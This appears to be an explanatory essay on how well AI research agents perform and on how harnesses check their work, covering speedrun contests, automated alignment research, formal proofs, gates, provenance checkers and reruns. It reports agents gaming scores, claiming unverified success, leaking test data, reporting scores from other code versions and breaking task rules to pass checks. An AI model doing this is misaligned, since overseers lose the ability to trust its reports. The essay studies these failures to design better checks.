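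One objection to the essay is that these tasks are not really long. To rebuild a program, a worker can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, make the new version match, and run the other tests to make sure nothing else broke. A large team could finish the program this way even if each member stayed for only a few days and knew little about the rest of the program. Searching for security flaws is just as easy to divide, since different people can look in different places.

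On this view, the horizon that matters is how long each worker must stay on the project, which may be a few days or a week for Greenblatt's tasks. If the objection is right, such projects should also have the flaws of work done by a team of short-term workers. That team would write code that is hard to maintain and make many mistakes in anything the tests don't cover, which resembles what agents produce.

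Greenblatt agreed that the horizon might be only a few days by this measure, but replied that a short horizon would then matter more than an ordinary one of the same length. If agents could match a team whose members each stay for a week, using at most about 100 times the usual labour, they might speed up AI research considerably. Agents may also suit this way of working better than people do, because they quickly absorb a project's written notes.

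Easy checking and the splitting of work into small pieces overlap as explanations for why agents last longer. A worker who knows little about the project can change it safely only if tests show when the change breaks someone else's part. Meyerson and colleagues likewise needed both to solve a million-step puzzle: they split it into small pieces and used a vote to check each one.

Comparing tasks that have only one of the two properties could show whether ease of checking or ease of splitting better explains why agents last longer. Summarising a thousand papers is easy to split but hard to check, while finding a fast algorithm for a difficult problem is the reverse. Greenblatt acknowledges that software built around complex algorithms is less suited to step-by-step improvement. If agents lasted longer on the algorithm than on the summaries, checking would be the better explanation.

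### A research contest with an automatic score

Some machine-learning research is also easy to check. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. One track fixes the model and the data, and lets contestants change little besides the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's weights. The score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a loss of 3.28, where loss measures how badly it predicts new text.

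Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week competition that the company ran in May between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents trained about 10,000 models and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what an agent was doing. The agents made no progress when the harness accepted only new ideas.

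A larger test followed in August. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts without internet access, each using eight GPUs. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry reportedly needed 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
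| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in a day and doubled that over the following week. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score to work towards, and none of them used a similar amount of time as productively.

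The score is noisy, so the agents had to decide how many times to repeat an experiment. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds (numbers that set the chance elements of a run). The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so a recipe with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would pass only about once in a thousand tries. This implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If the agent could have submitted its best run instead of the average, the same recipe would have passed 69% of the time.

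Testing every idea eight times would have used up the computing time. The stronger agents repeated borderline experiments three times and did all eight runs only when they judged it worthwhile from their own estimate of the noise. Averaging three runs reduces the noise from 0.0013 to about 0.0007, and averaging eight to about 0.0005. Weaker agents rejected whole families of methods after a single run. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful method because of bugs in its own code.

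Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated at the top of the ranking. In 42, it also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller improvements by comparing two recipes on the same seed.

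Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and Prime Intellect concluded that "what separates them is how they run experiments". This fits the detection view, since the better agents were more able to tell a real gain from noise and a bad idea from a bug. However, those agents run on stronger models, which may also be better at everything else. A direct test would be to give the weaker models the stronger ones' rules for repeating experiments and measure how far they catch up.

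The ranking is also imprecise. Two runs of the same model and harness differed by about 54 steps after a day, and *The Life of a Negative Result* points out that 16 of the 18 gaps between neighbouring places are no larger than that. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued the most promising, which favours lucky runs. Even so, Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of second place. A week of easy checking improved the agents' results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

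### Safety research with automatic scores

Anthropic's fellowship programme tested agents on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the imperfect answers of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

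gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

A method scores 0 if the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a test that asks which of two chat replies is better. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Together, the agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

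The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so the score of 0.97 partly reflects fitting to that test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, none of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but also think agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

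A second experiment compared agents with a larger group of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train small open models out of ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train the model for about half an hour on one GPU.

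The score combined three to five benchmarks. A program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so agents had to improve on all of them. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

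For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. The best methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

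The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best would be expected to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The experiment therefore shows how much repeated testing helps, but provides little evidence about who has better first ideas. In a separate comparison, starting from a human idea made no measurable difference between 30 runs that did so and 30 that did not.

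The quality of the check mattered too. In one test, the agents improved performance on a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* reports that the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and made the model worse on a third. Agents can keep improving a score for days without improving what it is meant to measure. In both experiments, some agents also tried to game the score.

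### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect check. In a language such as Lean, a small program called a kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel detects every logical error, so d is 1 for these errors in the chain model. It also reports where each error occurred, so the agent can fix that step and continue.

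Agents have used proof checkers to write very long proofs. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, although people had expected the work to take years. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines and passed six checkers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Without a checker, a proof of that length with an average of one undetected error per million lines would have about a one in 36 million chance of containing no errors.

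In December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded operator (a type of linear map) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. An internal Claude model constructed an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument.

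This counterexample helps answer the objection about splitting. Separate copies of a model can prove the many small statements that make up a formal proof. But someone must first find a construction that makes those statements worth proving, and mathematicians had looked for one for decades. The result is therefore evidence that agents can also produce new ideas in a field where they can check those ideas reliably.

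A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended theorem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore covered both the proof and the statement. The auditors rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three independent kernels. They then expanded every definition in the statement to make sure it concerned Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

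This second check often matters. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem their paper claimed. A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving. Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

In the deduplication study, a program could likewise confirm that the paper reports the logged scores correctly, but no such program exists for judging whether the comparison was fair.

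### From mathematics to AI research

People disagree about how much the success in mathematics implies for AI research as a whole. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes a change of mind over three months, prompted partly by progress in fields where results are easy to verify. The forecasts differ widely, though they do not all concern the same milestone:

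| Forecaster | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Slightly under a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
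| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | About a 20% chance of the same explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

The figures for Kokotajlo and Erdil come from a debate that Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel does not claim that current models are already enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day says that nothing there resembles what the essay describes. Patel replies that it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and expect it to automate all office work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

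Agents' success on easily checked tasks may carry over to AI research because the field has more automatic scores than most sciences. Programs can measure a model's loss, benchmark results and running speed. Greenblatt also thinks that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so agents with mediocre judgement but great speed could add a lot. Anthropic suggests that trying very many ideas might make up for a weak sense of which ones are promising. If agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, developers could use it to train agents on research that is hard to grade.

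The objection is that the scores cover only part of the work. Greenblatt argues that not much of today's AI research is both cheap to check and free of new ideas. Within that small share, agents can write a fast version of a precisely specified model, build internal tools or improve prompts against a good benchmark. Most other research needs either an expensive experiment to test the result or judgement to choose the question, set up the experiment and interpret the outcome. Greenblatt found that poor judgement was the main obstacle to automating small safety projects, because agents considered results good when they were not. Agents seemed at least several years away from using scarce computing time better than the best human experts.

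In Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended test, experts rejected both of the agents' papers, which supports this side. Some important judgements also take far longer than a research project. In June, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was right, and no company can wait that long for a signal to train a model.

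Progress on such work may also be hard to see, because a judge who only accepts or rejects attempts won't notice improvement until one meets an expert's standard. METR's staff saw agents' designs for new evaluations go from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year, so agents could be improving steadily even if every attempt is rejected.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether small, cheap experiments predict what works in large models. In the two Anthropic studies, the training methods for the ten faults worked on larger models, but the weak-to-strong method did not help Claude Sonnet 4. A company could test this by having agents rank fifty methods on small models, then applying all fifty to a large model and comparing the rankings. If the rankings agreed closely, agents could do most of the search on small models, and Patel's timetable would look more plausible. If they did not,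 each promising method would need an expensive test on a large model, and someone would have to choose which tests to run.

### How human review would limit speed

If people continue to check the results by hand, their time limits how much faster research can go. Suppose a project takes a researcher T hours, an agent does it a times faster, and a person then reviews the result for R hours. If only a share q of the agent's results are sound, the speed-up per sound result is

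speed-up = qT / (T/a + R)

This assumes that the reviewer is always right, starts when the agent finishes and handles one project at a time. For a project of 100 hours and a review of 10 hours:

| Sound share of the results reviewed | Agent 10 times faster | Agent 100 times faster | Agent takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 81% | 4.1 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

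Once agents are 100 times faster than people, more speed hardly raises output, while better filtering raises it much more. The second row repeats the first with an automatic check added before human review, which removes 90% of the wrong results and none of the sound ones. More human reviewers would also raise output, but each sound result would still take the same number of reviewer hours.

An automatic score reduces the work of reviewing results by helping people choose which ones to check. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to review at an hour each. With a trustworthy ranking, that person could concentrate on the ten winners. Open-ended research has no such ranking, so the reviewer has to read everything or trust another agent's judgement.

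Some checks are slow even when nobody has to read the results. Each method in that study trained for about half an hour, so one GPU could run up to 48 a day. Chen and colleagues expect that more serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days. A test that took three days would allow only 1/144 as many attempts on the same hardware, however quickly the agents came up with ideas.

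## What can checks built into the work supply, and where do they fail?

In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) argue that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. A laboratory can save some of its reviewers' time by building checks into the project that the harness runs whether or not the agent sees a need. A check becomes a gate if the agent must pass it before continuing or making a claim.

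Every check compares the work with something else, such as a plan, a known answer or a log, so it can reveal only errors that make the two differ.

### A plan written before the runs

Before the first experiment, the agent writes down what it will run, how it will score the results and what outcome would count against its hypothesis. The harness then stores a dated copy that the agent cannot edit. In the deduplication study, the plan might be to train each model three times, use the final score instead of the best one, and repeat every document the same number of times.

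Comparing the finished work with the plan reveals missing runs (such as the four that Claude Fable 5 never scheduled), choices the agent made after seeing the results, and changes of method. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an addition to an existing model but codes it as a replacement. The score then supports a different comparison from the planned one.

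An agent can ignore an instruction to write a plan unless a gate blocks its experiments until the plan exists. Lee and colleagues told their agents to write dated plan files, but no gate enforced this, so an agent could run its experiments without a plan.

Checking work against a saved plan cannot reveal a mistake in the plan itself, and faulty plans or policies caused most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Plans also have to change when an early result is surprising. The harness can require the agent to record each change and the reason for it before the next run, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is good.

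### Tests with known answers

A known-answer test runs the code on input for which the researcher knows the correct output. For the duplicate finder, the input could be 1,000 documents that include 50 planted near-copies and 50 unrelated articles with the same header. The script should delete the copies and keep the articles. The faulty script, which compares only opening lines, would fail immediately.

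Another check runs the program on data with no pattern to find. If the agent shuffles all the labels and its model still scores well above chance on the test set, test answers have probably leaked into training.

These tests catch coding errors, but only those the chosen cases expose. An agent that never thinks of shared headers won't plant any in its tests. If the agent writes both the script and the test, one misunderstanding can make both wrong, so it helps to take some cases from elsewhere, such as a published result or a problem with an exact solution.

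Code can also pass its tests without implementing the method in the paper. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 repositories by hand, each containing a report, code and results from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. In 28, they found a mismatch between the report and the code or its settings, or a similar fault. The most common problem, found in ten repositories, was code that ran but differed substantially from the method described. One report credited a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a technique that the evaluation code did not use.

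### Repeated runs and held-out data

Training each model several times with different random seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.8 points, so an apparent gain of one point could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point at the usual 5% significance level, the agent would need about 16 runs of each model.

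Running more seeds does not remove an error that every run shares. If the script deleted the wrong documents, 16 runs would give a precise estimate of the effect of deleting those documents instead of the intended ones. The harness also has to log every run, or the agent could report only the seeds that went well.

Researchers can check whether a method works only on the examples used to develop it by testing it on held-out data, which are examples set aside for a final test. This check becomes less reliable each time the agent sees the score. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If an agent tried 100 equally good versions whose errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about three points better than it is. Real versions share many errors, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

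A harness can prevent this by hiding the data from the agent and releasing one score at the end. Relying on the agent is riskier, since Shen and colleagues found leaked test data or labels in 7 of the 96 repositories. Even if the data stays hidden, the score cannot show that a method works on other kinds of data.

### Gates that demand evidence before a claim

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested whether gates stop agents from claiming work they cannot document. EviBound has two gates:

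- **Approval, before the task runs.** The agent submits a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the measurements it will log, with an acceptable range for each. Three agents must approve the contract. They reject placeholders and measurements that a program could not check.
- **Verification, after the task runs.** A program looks up the run in MLflow, which records experiments. It confirms that the run finished, that every promised file exists and that any required measurement falls within its range.

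The agent can retry each stage at most twice. Chen gave the same eight tasks to three setups, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Setup | Tasks verified (of 8) | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to reflect on and criticise its own work | 0 | The agent claimed success on all eight |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 (Chen gives both figures) | The gate rejected two after they had run |
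| Both gates | 7 | The approval gate blocked one before it ran |

The first row shows that the agent's claims of success were worthless as evidence, and that prompts alone did not change this. It does not show that the agent invented eight results, because logging to MLflow was optional in that setup and the agent may have done the work without logging it.

Chen counts the two rejected tasks in the second row as hallucinations, although the gate had stopped both claims. In one, the agent promised eight measurements but logged five. In the other, it did not replace a placeholder for the run's name or save its output. The approval gate therefore stopped no additional false claims. It helped by catching faulty contracts before the agent spent time on them.

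The approval gate also had drawbacks. The first of those tasks passed under both gates after the system cut its contract from eight measurements to the five the code already produced. The claim was honest, but the agent had done less than it first promised. EviBound also sends the contract back for revision when a measurement falls outside its range, which could let the agent relax a target it has missed. The task that the approval gate blocked had passed when Chen used verification alone.

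This test is very small, with tasks of two to eight minutes and only one run per setup. Chen argues that one run is enough because a record either exists or does not. That is true of looking up a record, but an agent may save its files in one run and not in the next.

The gates also check little about the science. Chen's example contract allowed any loss from 0 to 5 and required only one pass through the training data, so a model trained on the wrong documents would probably meet it.

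### Tracing each number to its source

Provenance is the recorded link from a reported number to the run that produced it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a minimum record that includes every candidate result, the operation that produced it, its scores, the decisions about which results to keep, any human interventions, and a link from each claim to its evidence. The selection decisions matter because a number can be correctly linked to its run even if that run was chosen as the best of ten.

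Few agents keep such a record, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that reconstructs the links from whatever files the agent left. It uses no AI model and works in five steps:

1. **Collect.** The checker extracts each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding text or the table's labels. It also lists every number in the agent's result files, with its label and file name. It ignores code and prose, because a number typed there does not show that an experiment produced it.
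2. **Match the value.** It looks for entries that round to the reported number, leaving out large dumps of raw data.
3. **Score the context.** It measures how many words each matching entry's label shares with the text around the number.
4. **Try decoys.** It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers that the paper did not report.
5. **Give a verdict.** It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy's score. If an entry matches but fails either test, the number is "unattributed". If nothing matches, it is "untraced".

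The context score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file name. If C has nine words, E has six and they share four, the two sets contain 11 different words in total and the score is 4 / (√11 · √9) = 0.40. Long, generic labels score lower because they increase the total.

In one paper, an agent reported that the half-chain entropy of a quantum system rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files round to this value. The better match, 0.87487, was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. The decoy values ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759 and all scored lower, so the checker certified the number.

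Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for part of a model. The value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, not a measured result. That match scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. Human annotators, who did not see the checker's verdict, also judged that the number came from the wrong source.

A simple search of the files for the value would have accepted 0.1000. In the two hand-labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Most of these numbers appear in the files but are misattributed, so the search finds them. At best, it could have rejected the six that the annotators could not find, but some of those matched an entry by coincidence.

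The context score and the decoys guard against different mistakes. Of the numbers the checker accepted, 77% were supported without the context score and 92% with it. The decoys did not improve this share, but when the researchers tested numbers they had deliberately made wrong, the decoys reduced the share that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the annotators and asked it to judge each number. These are the results on all 211 labelled numbers:

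| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value search | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |
| Checker | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |

In total, the checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%) were supported. The sample deliberately included many certified numbers. After weighting to correct for this, the checker certified only about a quarter of all results and about a third of the supported ones.

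In the held-out sample, annotators found the right source for 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers, so treating a missing certificate as a sign of error would be wrong more often than right. Some supported numbers went uncertified because their sentence reported several results at once, and others because a log line or a vaguely labelled entry scored higher than the true source.

Using both methods works better than either alone. Among the numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both the checker and Claude accepted were supported. A laboratory could let the checker certify what it can, have a model sort the rest, and send the doubtful ones to a person.

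Recording provenance while writing is easier than reconstructing it afterwards. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud research system that tags each number in its draft with a line of the experiment log. A program then compares the two, and 627 of 639 numbers matched. However, the check allows a 5% difference and compares only the numbers, so a real number from the wrong experiment could pass if its tag pointed to that experiment's line in the log.

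Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers into the paper directly from labelled result files, which they think would remove most misattribution. This would prevent mistyped values, though the agent could still pick the wrong label.

### When a traceable number is still misleading

Provenance cannot show that the experiment was sound. Every number in the deduplication paper could trace to the right run even if the duplicate finder had deleted the wrong articles. In its case studies, *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* found that records were often enough to verify claims, but that separate checks were needed to determine which component had caused an improvement and whether the result held beyond the benchmark.

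Tracing a result to the run that produced it also doesn't show that the result is new. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a well-known automated materials project that had to publish a correction to its main claims. The compounds it had called novel were new to its prediction system but not necessarily to science, and one had leaked from the training data.

### An independent rerun

Rerunning the submitted code on another machine, without the agent's help, tests whether it produces the reported results. Shen and colleagues began with 188 AutoSOTA repositories but could not check 92 of them. In 79 of those, a dataset or trained model was unavailable, and the others lacked the code or the report. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution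 records needed to reproduce a run.

Of the 96 repositories that Shen and colleagues could check, 33 reproduced their reported numbers. Most of the failures they analysed came from practical obstacles, such as broken evaluation programs and missing files, so the other 63 reports were not necessarily false. In one case, a rerun scored 30.66 on a measure of image quality instead of the reported 32.24, because the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page.

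Reproducing a number does not prove that the paper describes it correctly. In 8 of the 33 successful reruns, the code did not match the paper's claims. Rerunning the code alone would have missed all eight mismatches, but an automated reading of the code caught seven.

Rerunning submitted code is good at exposing one kind of selective reporting, in which a paper gives a score from a different version of the program. Meng and colleagues ran the submitted code from five research systems and compared its scores with those in the papers. Between 5 and 12 of each system's 12 papers matched. For The AI Scientist v2, four of the seven mismatches arose because the writing model had taken a score from a different version. One of these four papers reported 25.39, but the submitted version scored 22.79. Another reported a score worse than the true one, so the substitution did not always make the result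 look better.

The researchers built the system with 12 matches themselves and designed it to meet the standard behind the audit. At the other end of the range, some of AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing helper files and random variation between runs, so a failed rerun is a reason to investigate a claim but doesn't prove it false.

### How reliable are AI judges and reviewers?

Some checks, such as whether the code matches the method, need judgement, and people increasingly delegate them to AI models. Shen and colleagues compared three automated auditors, all based on GPT-5.4, on the 96 repositories they had audited by hand. Their published accuracy figures imply these counts for reading the code:

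| Auditor | Faulty repositories caught | Sound repositories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A method adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 |
| ReAgent (Shen and colleagues' system) | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 |

The first auditor caught every fault because it flagged almost everything. ReAgent greatly reduced false alarms by extracting each claim from the report and looking for the code that implements it, but about two in five of its warnings were still wrong.

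Judges also disagree with one another. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times, and its gradings agreed on 90% of the criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of 30 papers on integrity, twice as many as Astra had. The two judges agreed on 81% of the integrity criteria, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most criteria pass. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

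The pass rates therefore depend on the judge. Claude was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's own models, failing them on 8.1% of criteria, while Astra failed the same papers on 16.7%. The gap was smaller for other developers' papers, but with only 30 papers, that difference could be due to chance. Nobody has compared the disputed verdicts with those of human experts, so it is unknown which judge is more accurate.

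A judge may also check too little. Astra rated the integrity of Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge had an average of only about 2.4 criteria per paper on whether numbers were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers carefully and the rest less carefully.

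AI reviewers have overrated some AI-written papers, as the agents' own reviewers did in Kirgis and colleagues' study. But an AI reviewer that Meng and colleagues used accepted only 9 of 75 AI-written papers and rated their soundness well below their clarity.

However, that reviewer gave scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10 to three papers that ScientistOne wrote on the same task. Meng and colleagues think the rejected papers contained exaggerated claims, so the scores may reflect real differences. Still, a laboratory that generated several papers and kept the one with the best review would partly be selecting for the reviewer's mistakes.

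### Passing a check without doing the work

Every automatic check measures something that usually accompanies good work, such as a file, a score or a matching number, but an agent can sometimes produce these without doing the work. Meng and colleagues flagged 11 of 75 submissions for breaking a task's rules to raise the score. Ten came from The AI Scientist v2, and the researchers attribute most of those to a poor fit between that system and the benchmark, not to an attempt to cheat.

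Such cases are also hard to detect consistently. Another submission contained the same exploit as one of the flagged papers, but only two of five AI judgements identified it, so the submission passed by majority vote.

An agent does not have to intend this. Suppose a check lets through 10% of wrong results and the agent keeps revising until it passes. If each revision is still wrong and has an independent chance of getting through, the probability of passing within m attempts is

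1 − (1 − F)^m

where F is the false acceptance rate. With F = 10%, it is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. Detailed feedback may raise it further, because the agent learns what the check measures. Some of the agent's revisions will fix the error, so limiting retries also costs some good results.

A harness can make checks harder to game by preventing the agent from changing them, recording failed attempts, and keeping some checks hidden until the end. If results that pass the visible checks often fail the hidden ones, the agent has learned to pass the visible checks rather than do the task well. Random inspections by people can reveal problems that neither set of checks covers.

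### What checks cost and where to put them

A check saves work if it catches an error before the agent builds on it. The expected saving is

e · d · W − c

where e is the chance that the step is wrong, d is the chance that the check notices, W is the later work that an early catch would save, and c is the cost of the check. All the work is in the same unit, such as hours.

Suppose that in the deduplication study, the script has a 5% chance of being wrong, and reading fifty deleted documents takes 10 minutes and would reveal an error 80% of the time if there is one. If training takes 72 hours, checking before training saves an average of 2.7 hours. Even a two-hour check would save time on average. The same check after training could still keep a false result out of the paper, but it would not save the training time.

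Now suppose the agent makes 100 small edits to its plotting code, each with a 1% chance of error. A one-minute check after each edit catches 90% of the errors and saves 10 minutes per error caught. The checks take 100 minutes in total and save nine on average. A few thorough checks can therefore be worth more than many light ones if they are placed on the steps that the most later work depends on, even when those steps are short. The duplicate finder, for example, may take only an hour to write, but every later result depends on it.

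This calculation has not been tested on research agents, and few studies measure the overhead of checks. Chen's eight tasks took 24 minutes without gates, 28 with verification alone and 26 with both gates. Early checking may have saved time by preventing wasted runs, but each setup was tried only once, which is not enough to establish a two-minute difference. The paper's figures also conflict. It puts the added time at 8.3% but elsewhere attributes 55% of the running time to approval, retries and verification.

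For longer projects, reading and grading can take much less time than doing the work. Lee and colleagues report that the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce and 63 hours to grade, about 3% as long. Rerunning experiments takes far more resources than grading, since a full rerun repeats the computation. A laboratory could rerun the main comparison in every paper and repeat all the experiments only for results that others plan to build on.

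When a check finds an error, the amount of work to redo depends on whether the harness has recorded what the error affected. *EviGraph* (2026) describes a research system that stores the problem, hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims as a linked graph. When the evidence for a claim fails a check, the system finds the earliest weak point and redoes only the work that depends on it. It saves the graph before a repair so that a failed attempt does not damage evidence that has already passed. With such a graph, an agent that fixed the duplicate finder would have to retrain the model that used its output, but could keep the model trained on the full text.
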